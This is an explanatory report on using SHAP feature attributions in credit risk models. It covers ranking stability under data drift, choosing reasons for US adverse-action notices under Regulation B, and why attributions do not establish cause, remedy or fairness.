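| Above 70% | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.320 |

The importance of utilisation may hardly change in such a case. In the scorecard described earlier, each step up in utilisation adds 0.69 to the log-odds of default. If the lender always uses the current applicants as the reference, the mean absolute SHAP value of utilisation falls from 0.49 to 0.47, even though the average log-odds of default have risen by 0.31. This is because the mean absolute SHAP value measures how far applicants typically are from the reference, and they are about as spread out as before. If the lender keeps the original applicants as the reference, the value rises to 0.55. Lenders that compare rankings over time therefore need to record which reference they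 used.

Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that the rule of thumb for interpreting the population stability index (PSI) ignores the number of applicants and the number of bands. With ten bands, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09 for 100 new applicants and about 0.001 for 10,000. The PSI is also infinite if a band that had applicants before is now empty.

Tiwari's model ranked borrowers by risk about equally well in 2017 and 2018, with an AUC of 0.71. The default rate fell from 23.1% to 15.8%, and in 2018 the predicted probabilities differed from the actual default rates by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how many of the loans a model flags actually default, fell from 0.41 to 0.30. This mostly reflects the lower default rate, since a random model's score on this measure equals the default rate. Tiwari's model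 scored 1.8 times the default rate in 2017 and 1.9 times in 2018.

The 2018 borrowers may also be unusual, because Tiwari kept only loans that borrowers had fully repaid or the lender had written off. Lending Club's loans ran for three or five years, so any 2018 loan in this dataset had been repaid or written off early. This selection may explain some of the change in utilisation and in the default rate.

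### What a fixed model's ranking leaves out

SHAP uses the model and the applicants' features, but not whether the applicants went on to default. If a recession doubled the default rate among applicants with the same features as before, a fixed model would still give them the same predictions and attributions, so the ranking would not change.

*Predicting Market Troughs* (2025), a paper about forecasting low points in financial markets, compares SHAP charts for the first and second halves of its test period and finds them nearly identical. It treats this as strong evidence that the economic relationships the model had learned still held, but testing that would require comparing the model's predictions with what happened in each half.

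Rankings can also stay the same when noise in the features makes a model less accurate. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added random noise to test data without retraining their models. On a synthetic dataset, a random forest's AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.846, but the top five features by TreeSHAP stayed in the same order. With a different kind of noise on data from a US consumer spending survey, the AUC barely changed, from 0.870 to 0.866, but only one of the top three features kept its rank.

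Zafar and colleagues propose combining SHAP with three other signals: a decision tree that imitates the model, a test for changes in the features, and an estimate of accuracy based on the model's own confidence. Their system raises an alarm if any one signal changes enough. It did so in all 22 experiments, including one on German Credit where the AUC had not changed, so a lender would still have to find out which alarms mattered.

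### A model retrained every year

John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, studied rankings from a default model retrained each year. The data cover loans from 2015 to 2024 and are probably simulated, at least in part. John never names their source, refers to a "multi-year simulation" and "simulated recessionary conditions", and leaves tests on real bank data to future work.

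For each test year, John trained XGBoost on all the earlier years and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. The AUC was modest, between 0.63 and 0.66. Comparisons between consecutive years gave these ranges:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.758 | 0.912 |
| Top-ten Jaccard overlap | 0.818 | 1.0 |

In the least stable comparison, about 12% of feature pairs changed order, but the top-ten lists never differed by more than one feature. Cosine similarity stayed near 1 because it depends mostly on the largest attributions. For two lists of importance values, a and b, it is:

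cosine = Σ aⱼbⱼ / (√Σaⱼ² × √Σbⱼ²)

In 2024, the top features were loan amount (0.055), debt-to-income ratio (0.034) and credit score (0.023). Suppose three minor features have values of 0.006, 0.005 and 0.004 one year and 0.004, 0.005 and 0.006 the next, while the top three stay the same. This reversal lowers Kendall's tau to 0.60. The cosine similarity between the two years is still 0.999, because the minor features account for less than 2% of the sum of squared values. If only loan amount and debt-to-income ratio swapped values, the cosine similarity would still be 0.91. If every attribution halved instead, it would be exactly 1.

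John reports that income and employment status became more important in downturns, while credit score became less important. This is plausible, since a job loss can lead to default before it affects a credit score. But if the data are simulated, the result may only reproduce the simulation's assumptions. The rankings are also similar from year to year partly because the models share most of their training data. The 2024 model learned from nine years of loans, eight of which the 2023 model had also used. A lender that trains only on the most recent two or three years could see larger changes.

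John also tried three ways of making explanations steadier. The most consistent gains came from using a reference that is updated over time, such as the applicants of the last six months. This suits a lender that wants to compare each applicant with current ones, but it changes the comparison from one period to the next. Another method uses a simple regression model to adjust attributions toward past patterns when they depart from them, which could hide a real change in how the credit model works.

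### The 2008 crisis and the pandemic

The clearest evidence from a real shock comes from *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019), which uses American credit bureau records from before, during and after the 2007–2009 crisis. Its model averages the predictions of a neural network and boosted trees, and predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind within two years. One model learned from borrowers in the first quarter of 2006 and another from borrowers in the first quarter of 2008. Their SHAP rankings include both a fixed-model comparison and a retrained one:

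| Feature | 2006 model, 2006 borrowers | 2006 model, 2008 borrowers | 2008 model, 2008 borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total debt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of mortgages | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Worst payment status on any account | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Number of open credit cards | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Months since last payment 30–180 days late | 5 | 5 | 34 |
| Card debt as a share of total debt | 11 | 9 | 6 |

The top five features kept their order under the 2006 model as the crisis began. Under the 2008 model, the time since the last late payment fell from 5th to 34th, and its mean absolute SHAP value fell from 0.020 to 0.004. Because the borrowers were the same, this change came from the new model.

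The reason the new model differed is less clear. Late payments may have become less informative once people with clean records also began to default. The model may also have used related features instead, such as the worst payment status. Chance could have played a part, since the comparison has only one model per period. But the feature ranked 36th when a model trained on 2009 borrowers was applied to 2011 borrowers, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

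A lender couldn't have seen this change in early 2008 from either the old ranking or the AUC. Building the 2008 model required knowing who had defaulted by early 2010, so the latest model available was from 2006. That model had an AUC of 0.925 on the 2008 borrowers, similar to earlier models, although actual default rates were somewhat higher than predicted at the height of the recession.

Evidence from 2020 is less direct because it comes from models that didn't predict loan default. Zafar and colleagues trained two models on consumer spending data from 2017 to 2019 and applied them to 2020 data without adding noise. The AUC fell from 0.859 to 0.845 for the random forest and from 0.856 to 0.829 for XGBoost. The random forest's top five features didn't change, while XGBoost kept four of its five, only two of them in the same position. Whether the pandemic appeared to change the ranking therefore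 depended on the model.

The pandemic also affected credit differently from the 2008 crisis. Tan found that 0.68% of loans made in 2020 defaulted, compared with 0.83% to 0.89% of loans made in 2015 and 2016. Codes for payment relief appeared in the recent histories of 7.2% of the loans made in early 2020, but about 0.5% of those made in 2021. Such relief can change what a payment record means, because a borrower with a payment holiday may miss payments without being recorded as late.

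### Finding out why a ranking changed

Several causes can produce the same change in a ranking, but a lender can check for them separately:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat the explanation, and retrain on the same loans with other seeds |
| Different applicants | Use the old model and old reference to explain both groups of applicants |
| Different reference | Explain the same applicants against both references |
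| Different model | Use both models to explain the same applicants against the same reference |
| Changed link between features and default | Compare the default rates of similar borrowers before and after |
| Changed records | Ask the data supplier about new codes, definitions or sources |

Analysts should first check how much rankings vary by chance, because only a larger change needs another explanation. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, changing only the training seed moved one feature by up to 46 places.

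Suppose utilisation rises from fourth to first after a lender's yearly retraining. Retraining last year's model with other random seeds ranks it between third and fifth, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Last year's model still ranks it fourth for this year's applicants, and the new model ranks it first even for last year's applicants, so the lender can conclude that the models differ. The lender then checks actual defaults and finds that the rate for borrowers with high utilisation has risen from 6% to 12%, while the rate for everyone else is still 3%. The new model has probably learned a real change. If both default rates had stayed the same, the lender would next check what its developers had changed, such as the model's settings or the other features.

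Comparing applicants one feature at a time can miss changes in how features combine. *Explanation Shift* (2023) gives an example with two features that are unrelated in the old data and have a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. Each feature's own distribution is unchanged, so a standard test on each one finds nothing, but the same test on their SHAP values detects the change. In credit, this could happen if high utilisation and late payments began to occur together more often, and the model added extra risk for borrowers with both. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also monitors the full spread of attributions, and compares this approach with seven others, including one based on importance rankings. However, a change in the spread doesn't show whether the model's predictions have become less accurate.

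A change in measurement can be mistaken for a change in the population. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks everyone's credit record for marketing purposes. The checks add an enquiry to every potential customer's record. If a model's predicted risk increases with the number of enquiries, its predictions rise although nobody has become riskier. The PSI rises as it would if the lender had attracted a different kind of applicant.

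Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, offer a formal way to separate changes in applicants from changes in how their features relate to default. They measure each change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and use the fact that the total splits into two parts:

total change = change in features + change in outcomes given features

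One method estimates the total change between old and new records by training a classifier to tell them apart using both features and outcomes. A second classifier uses only the features, and subtracting its result from the first leaves the change in outcomes among people with the same features. Permutation and simulation tests then show whether each change is larger than chance would produce.

Maia Polo and colleagues applied this method to Brazilian credit data from August 2019 to May 2020, with 20,000 people sampled per month. The features drifted throughout. From February 2020, changes in the outcomes, including among people with similar features, made up a larger share of the total change. They suggest that longer payment periods and lower interest rates during the pandemic may explain this, but they didn't test it.

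This method needs outcomes, which take a year to observe for a twelve-month default model. The Brazilian study used a shorter window, predicting whether people would fall 30 days behind on payments within three months. A lender could track a similar early measure alongside its main model, although early arrears don't always lead to default.

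## From a ranking to the stated reasons for a denial

A US lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A SHAP ranking can suggest candidate reasons, but the lender has to decide whom to compare her with, how to treat features that act together, and how to word the result. Each decision can change the reasons she receives, and US law leaves much of this to the lender.

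### The duty to give reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, age and other characteristics, and required lenders to give reasons for denying credit. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), lawmakers added this requirement because they expected lenders who had to explain their denials to discriminate less, and because they wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short and correct any errors.

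Regulation B puts the Act into practice. The duty covers refusals of credit, and also closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a limit. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, also publishes an official commentary. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* contains the rules that matter most for a feature ranking:

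- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness may puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, so four is the usual limit.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short.

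A feature ranking can supply the reasons for a refusal only when the model's score led to it. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy, wherever that feature ranks in the model. If an applicant meets the score cutoff but a loan officer turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that uses a credit bureau's score must also disclose the key factors behind that score, but it must still give its own reasons for the refusal.

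### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB had issued two circulars on these notices. The first, in 2022, confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms owe applicants the same accurate reasons as any other lender. The second, in 2023, covered the proper use of the agency's sample forms. In May 2025 the CFPB (2025) withdrew both, along with many other guidance documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one. Lenders lost an official reading of the rules, but the regulation and its commentary on notices stayed in force.

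In April 2026, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* amended the regulation to remove the effects test, under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination if it fell disproportionately on a protected group without a legitimate justification. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The amendment did not change the section on notices, so a lender using boosted trees must still give refused applicants accurate reasons, just as a lender using a scorecard must.

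### Two accepted comparisons

The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a credit score. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The first method uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants. The lender may also use any other method with substantially similar results.

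Even on a simple scorecard, the two methods can lead to different reasons. Suppose the passing mark is 130 points and an applicant scores 90:

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall, just passed | Shortfall, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 38 | 55 | 8 | 25 |
| Utilisation | 15 | 35 | 37 | 20 | 22 |
| Length of history | 20 | 32 | 31 | 12 | 11 |
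| Recent inquiries | 25 | 28 | 30 | 3 | 5 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name utilisation and length of history under the first method, and payment history and utilisation under the second. The first method leaves out her payment history because many applicants who only just passed also had flawed payment records.

On a scorecard, these shortfalls are the same size as the applicant's Shapley attributions against the same group, because the score is the sum of the points for each factor. SHAP can therefore extend both methods to boosted trees and neural networks. But in those models a factor may have no separate score, and the commentary contains no rule for dividing an effect that two factors produce together.

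### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, set out a full procedure for choosing reasons. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The steps are:

1. Group features that measure much the same thing, such as the number of accounts 30 days late and the total amount overdue.
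2. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
3. Run the model on composites of the two records and calculate each group's Shapley value in log-odds.
4. Name the groups with the largest values as the reasons.

SHAP with a single reference record is called baseline Shapley. With five groups, there are only 32 composite records, so the lender can calculate the values exactly. Nair and colleagues rejected LIME for this purpose because its linear approximation describes the model near the refused applicant, and the approved reference may be far away.

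They demonstrated the procedure on 50,000 simulated card accounts with ten features, whose individual distributions came from credit bureau data. The model was a neural network constrained so that, for example, more late payments never lowered the predicted risk. Applicants above a 25% probability of default were refused, and the reference, which had the 75th-percentile value of every feature, had a probability of 1.6%. For two refused applicants, the grouped attributions in log-odds were:

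| Group | Applicant at 29.4% | Applicant at 85.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| Balances | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Utilisation | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Late payments | 0.00 | 4.48 |

The first applicant's main reasons are her length of credit history and her inquiries. The second's are late payments and length of history.

Grouping changed the second applicant's reasons. Without grouping, the number of accounts 30 days late came first (1.85) and the amount overdue second (1.71), ahead of length of history (1.57), so both reasons in a two-reason notice would have concerned late payments. The separate values of the three late-payment features add up to 4.55, slightly more than the group's 4.48, because a group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' values. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that lenders therefore can't generally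 get grouped values by adding up ordinary TreeSHAP output.

The reference in this demonstration was far safer than an applicant needed to be for approval. The first applicant's log-odds were 3.24 above the reference's but only 0.22 above the cutoff. Her attributions mostly explain why she was riskier than an excellent applicant, not why she narrowly missed approval.

Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference to the lender. They say it is common to use the best or nearly best value of every feature, but suggest that medians may be more reasonable. Another option is the point on the cutoff nearest to the applicant, which shows the smallest change that would have got her approved. But this point differs for every applicant, which makes it harder to explain, and its position depends on a model that the lender has only estimated. A lender could also limit the search for the nearest point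 to changes in features that applicants can influence.

### The choice of approved applicants

Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov tested how much the reference matters when every reference applicant was barely approved. They simulated five sets of credit records, trained boosted trees on each, and set a cutoff that refused the riskiest 20%. They explained 400 refusals from each set, comparing each refused applicant with 50 approved applicants whose log-odds were within 0.3 of the cutoff.

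One version drew the 50 references at random, and the other chose those most similar to the refused applicant, measured by how often the model's trees sorted both into the same leaf. Switching from random to similar references changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data, while keeping the random references, changed it for about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of reference group therefore affected the reasons much more than the model's errors did.

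The overall frequency of each reason changed much less. Late payments were the first reason for 57% of applicants with random references and 51% with similar ones, while revolving credit (card balances, limits and utilisation) rose from 26% to 33%. A lender that monitored only these percentages could miss how many applicants would receive a different first reason.

One refused applicant had used 53% of her card limits and had one account at least 90 days late. Sudjianto and Burakov picked her because her attributions changed unusually sharply:

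| | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
| References' average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| References with a late payment | 54% | 100% |
| Her attribution for late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Her attribution for revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Her attribution for length of history | +0.40 | 0.00 |

Compared with random references, her utilisation was average and her late payments stood out. The similar references had all paid late too but used much less of their limits, so her use of revolving credit became the main reason for her denial.

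Both rankings describe the model correctly. Comparing her with the similar group shows what separated her from people with comparable records who got credit, but it understates how much her late payments counted against her relative to approved applicants in general. The random group is closer to the commentary's first method, which averages over everyone who just passed. The commentary sets no threshold for "substantially similar" results, so it doesn't settle whether the similar group is acceptable. A lender that chose the group after seeing the results could pick the reasons it preferred, so it should choose the rule in advance and apply it to everyone.

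### Evidence of default is a different quantity

A feature can also matter because it is associated with default, however the model uses it. Scorecard developers measure this association by weight of evidence, the logarithm of the ratio of the share of defaulters in a given band of the feature's values to the share of repayers in that band. An 85% utilisation gets the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year-old file with no late payments as in a two-year-old file with several.

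Sudjianto and Burakov propose a version that depends on the rest of the applicant's record, which they call conditional weight of evidence:

Wⱼ = log-odds of default given the whole record − log-odds of default given the record without feature j

Suppose 10% of people who share an applicant's other characteristics default, and 20% of those who also share her revolving credit details default. The odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the conditional evidence from those details is ln(2.25) = 0.81. A credit analyst could use this to judge how much her card use adds to the evidence in the rest of her file.

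Sudjianto and Burakov stress that this number isn't a reason for a denial. It involves no approved applicant, and it measures risk in the population, which the lender's model may have estimated incorrectly. It could also obscure a principal reason. If two credit bureaus report the same late payment, each report has zero conditional evidence because the other already contains it. A notice based on these values would omit the late payment even if it accounted for most of the applicant's high score.

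### Features that count only together

Even with the reference settled, ranking factors by Shapley value can leave an important one off the notice. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, an applicant has a short credit history, high utilisation, late payments and credit inquiries. The first two add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of what else is in the record.

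The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, so short history and high utilisation get 2 each. A two-reason notice therefore names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the other two problems would remove the whole joint effect and lower her log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor would. If her high utilisation were a reporting error, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

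One response would be to rank factors by how far the score falls when the lender corrects each one alone. Shanklin and colleagues show why this can fail too. Suppose the model instead adds the 4 if an applicant has either a short history or high utilisation, and adds nothing more if she has both. Correcting one problem then achieves nothing, because the other still triggers the penalty:

| Factor | Shapley value, both cases | Fall if corrected alone, penalty needs both | Fall if corrected alone, either is enough |
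|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The two cases have identical Shapley values, but the applicant needs to fix only one problem in the first case and both in the second. In the second case, a notice that lists two reasons omits the largest penalty under either ranking method.

A lender could find such effects by also correcting factors in pairs. Correcting history and utilisation together lowers the log-odds by 4 in both cases. Grouping features by correlation, as in the Wells Fargo procedure, won't necessarily put these two in the same group, because features can interact without being correlated. Giving four reasons would solve the problem here because there are only four factors, but a real model may have many more.

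### Tests of fidelity that disagree

It may seem that a lender could settle these questions by testing which list of reasons has the highest fidelity to the model. Shanklin and colleagues, who call fidelity "faithfulness", show that the answer can depend on the test. They compare three:

- Infidelity measures how far the attributions miss the actual changes in the model's output when the features change. Lower is better.
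- Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when the model gets only the named features. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when someone removes the named features. Higher is better.

They constructed a model with four features whose output is 20 with all of them present and 0 with none. They then scored three explanations of the same output, treating the two features with the largest attributions as the named ones:

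| Attributions to features 1–4 | Named features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test ranks a different explanation first. The first explanation gets a perfect infidelity score because its attributions equal the fall in output from removing each feature alone. But it does worst on sufficiency because features 1 and 2 by themselves produce an output of only 1. The third explanation does best on comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 reduces the output to almost nothing.

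All the figures are exact, so better measurement wouldn't remove this conflict. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that fidelity is an incomplete requirement. Even if everyone agrees that an explanation should describe the model accurately, someone still has to decide what the explanation claims, which changes to the record would test that claim, and how to combine the results. A notice that names two reasons might mean that the refusal depended on them or that they were enough to cause it, and either claim could be true without the other.

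They also show that the Wells Fargo procedure amounts to one such test. It selects the list that best matches how the score falls when the lender replaces different combinations of the applicant's factors with the reference's, with the combinations weighted as the Shapley value requires. These reasons are the most faithful by that test, but different ones could be the most faithful by another. Shanklin and colleagues built the four-feature model to produce such conflicts, so it shows that they are possible but not how often they occur in real default models.

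### What the law settles

Under US law, the reasons a lender gives for a denial must relate only to factors it scored, so it can't cite a feature that the model ignores. SHAP with conditional sampling can still assign importance to such a feature, so it is a risky basis for a denial notice.

The law is less definite about which reference group to use. Shanklin and colleagues argue for approved applicants close to the cutoff. The notice explains why the lender refused an application it might have approved, and the first method in the commentary uses applicants who just passed. Comparing the applicant with this group also shows her more clearly what standard she missed. These are good reasons to prefer the near-cutoff group, but the commentary equally allows an average over all applicants, including refused ones, so the lender doesn't have to use it.

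The rules don't specify which of the competing rankings to use when factors have joint effects. Both methods in the commentary assume that each factor has its own score. The ban on leaving out a principal reason doesn't help either, because the lender must first decide which reasons are principal. In the first version of the example, naming utilisation better serves the aim of helping applicants correct their records, because fixing it would lower the log-odds by 4. Shanklin and colleagues think a lender using Shapley values needs to answer this argument. They offer no replacement rule, because ranking by single corrections fails in the second version.

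### From features to reason codes

Lenders usually turn the leading features into standard phrases, or reason codes, such as "length of credit history". This removes much of the detail in an attribution. Nair and colleagues' first applicant would see length of history and inquiries on her notice, but not their shares of the gap to the reference (59% and 36%) or how close she had come to approval.

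When several features share a group, the lender also has to decide which one to name. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a high attribution for revolving credit could reflect high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. Their refused applicant owed about $16,200 on limits of $30,800, while the similar approved applicants owed about $8,100 on limits of $29,500. These figures rule out a low limit and suggest that high utilisation would be a fair description, but the lender couldn't have learned this from the grouped attribution alone.

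A reason code that omits the direction of an effect can mislead. The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet length of history was her second-largest adverse factor against the random references, because Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately made short credit histories less risky at high utilisation in their simulated data. The commentary would let the lender write only "length of credit history", which she would probably take to mean that hers was too short. Nair and colleagues argue that credit models should be required to follow expected directions, such as risk falling as a credit history lengthens, which would prevent this misunderstanding.

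The commentary limits how vague a reason can be. If a lender refuses someone because of overdue debts in her credit report, it must name the overdue debts, not just disclose that it used a credit report. A single group called "credit record" would therefore be too broad.

State law may give applicants some of the missing detail. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and to give them a way to correct errors. An applicant whose credit utilisation was recorded incorrectly could then find the mistake even if her notice listed only late payments and inquiries.

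## Why importance is not cause, remedy or proof of fairness

Even attributions that describe a model perfectly don't show what causes default, what would get an applicant approved, or whether the model is fair. If an applicant's notice lists cash withdrawals on her credit card, she can't conclude that such withdrawals make people default, or that she would get the loan if she stopped making them. If the ranking contains no protected trait, a manager still can't conclude that the model doesn't discriminate.

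### From importance to cause

The argument that a high-ranking feature causes default has three steps:

1. The model's predictions depend heavily on the feature.
2. The model predicts default well, so the feature must carry information about default.
3. Changing the feature would therefore change how many people default.

SHAP with independent draws is good evidence that the model depends on a feature, and outcome data can show that the feature carries information about default. But a feature can carry this information without affecting default, because something else may cause both the feature and the default.

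Suppose borrowers with unstable jobs often withdraw cash on their credit cards and also default more often, but the withdrawals themselves do no harm. A group of 1,000 borrowers might look like this:

| | Withdrew cash | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable job | 120 borrowers, 30 defaults | 80 borrowers, 20 defaults |
| Stable job | 80 borrowers, 4 defaults | 720 borrowers, 36 defaults |
| All | 200 borrowers, 34 defaults (17%) | 800 borrowers, 56 defaults (7%) |

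Whether or not they withdraw cash, borrowers with unstable jobs default at a rate of 25% and those with stable jobs at 5%. A lender that doesn't record job stability sees only the combined rates, which are higher for borrowers who withdrew cash. Its model adds 1.0 to the log-odds of default for anyone who withdrew cash, and SHAP correctly gives the withdrawal an attribution of +1.0 relative to a baseline borrower who made none.

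If the lender then blocked cash withdrawals, the model would give every borrower a 7% chance of default and predict 70 defaults. But 90 borrowers would still default, because blocking withdrawals would not make anyone's job more secure.

If the lender instead added job stability to the model, the attribution for withdrawals would fall to zero, even though the borrowers had not changed. Job stability would rank first, but that wouldn't prove it causes default either, since poor health could cause both unstable employment and default. The lender would need other evidence of causation, such as a trial that blocks withdrawals for a random half of customers and compares the two groups' default rates.

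Janzing and colleagues defended independent draws by arguing that a model's inputs cause its output. That is true, but it describes how the model calculates a prediction, not what causes borrowers to default. Deleting the withdrawal from a borrower's record lowers her predicted risk but does not change her actual risk.

### From importance to remedy

An applicant who only wants approval needs to know how the model would respond if she changed something, not what causes default. A large positive attribution doesn't reliably show this, because it compares her with a reference applicant who may be very different from her, and the model's output can vary in many ways between the two.

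Suppose her utilisation is 50% and the reference borrower's is 10%. Three models add these amounts to the log-odds for utilisation, whatever the other features are:

| Utilisation | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 50% (applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Her SHAP attribution for utilisation is 0.5 in all three models. Paying her cards down to 40% would lower her log-odds of default by 0.3 in model A, raise them by 0.3 in model B and leave them unchanged in model C. A lender can rule out model B by requiring that higher utilisation never lowers the predicted risk, but model C also meets that requirement.

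Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear. "Complete" means that the method satisfies the efficiency axiom, so the attributions add up to the whole gap. "Linear" means that if a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP meets both conditions. For any attribution a feature could receive and any way a model could behave near the applicant, some model has both.

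It follows that nobody can reliably use the attribution to tell whether raising a feature would raise or lower the prediction. Take any rule for guessing the direction from the attribution, and find its success rate on the model where it does worst, once among models where the prediction rises and once among models where it falls. Then:

worst success rate (rising) + worst success rate (falling) ≤ 1

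Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule guarantees more than a coin does.

The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to include the problem cases, as most neural networks are, and at least some reference applicants outside the neighbourhood of interest. The proof uses continuous functions made of straight pieces, so it doesn't strictly cover boosted trees, whose output changes in jumps, but trees can easily produce a shape like model C. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a blog post, argues that guarantees for explanation methods tend to hold only in such simple settings, where people could manage without an explanation.

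Lenders don't use worst-case models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small neural networks on each of eight datasets, including a public set of credit approvals. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the average prediction was higher above or below the original value. Guesses of this direction based on SHAP were close to random in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients (the slope of the prediction at the applicant's own values) sometimes did much better on tabular data, as one would expect of methods based on the model's behavior near those values.

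The experiment is a somewhat unfair test of SHAP, though, because it predicted a rise whenever the attribution exceeded a threshold, without considering whether the applicant's value was above or below the reference. In a linear model where income lowers risk, a low earner gets a positive attribution for income, and this rule would wrongly suggest that earning more would raise her risk. A careful reader would allow for that, but the theorem covers every rule, including careful ones.

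Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again with changed values. Suppose its output can't change faster than L times the change in a feature. To find out whether a change of up to δ can move the output by ε, the user tries n random values, and the chance of detecting such an effect is at least:

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, five tries give a 92% chance. The number of tries needed rises steeply when several features change together, to roughly 20,000 for ten features. Boosted trees have no such limit L, but their output changes only at the split values, so a lender can get a complete answer for a single feature by testing one value in each interval between splits.

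### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

SHAP can also rank a feature that makes no difference to an applicant's prediction above the one that settles it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two yes/no features. In credit terms, it might be a model that ignores late payments on joint applications:

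| Joint application | Late payment | Added to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes (the applicant) | 1.0 |
| Yes | No | 1.0 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| No | No | −0.5 |

If all four records are equally common, the average output is 0.75. Learning first that the application is joint raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1.0. Learning first about the late payment raises it to 1.25, and learning that the application is joint then lowers it by 0.25, to 1.0. The joint application's two contributions cancel, so its attribution is zero. The late payment contributes 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 0.25, even though removing it wouldn't change this applicant's score.

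Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest possible set of features that guarantees the prediction when fixed at the applicant's values. In this example, fixing the joint application alone guarantees the prediction, so the late payment is irrelevant. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) had already built a decision tree with four yes/no features in which the only irrelevant feature gets the largest attribution.

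Létoffé and colleagues construct continuous models with the same fault, so defenders of SHAP can't dismiss it by saying that real models aren't tiny tables. Switching to a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with a single reference doesn't remove the misleading cases either, according to *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024). The example above is one such case, because comparing the applicant with a sole applicant who has no late payment gives the joint application 0.5 and the late payment 1.0.

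A better defence is that SHAP and logical relevance measure different things. Sarpong and Commey show that attributions can conflict without either being wrong, because they are based on different comparisons. In the example, the late payment gets credit because it would raise the expected score of someone whose application type was unknown. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) objects that if a decisive feature can get zero, it is hard to see what the number could mean without misleading people. That goes too far, since a difference from an average is a meaningful quantity. But the criticism is right that zero is misleading when read, as it commonly is, as "this didn't matter to her decision".

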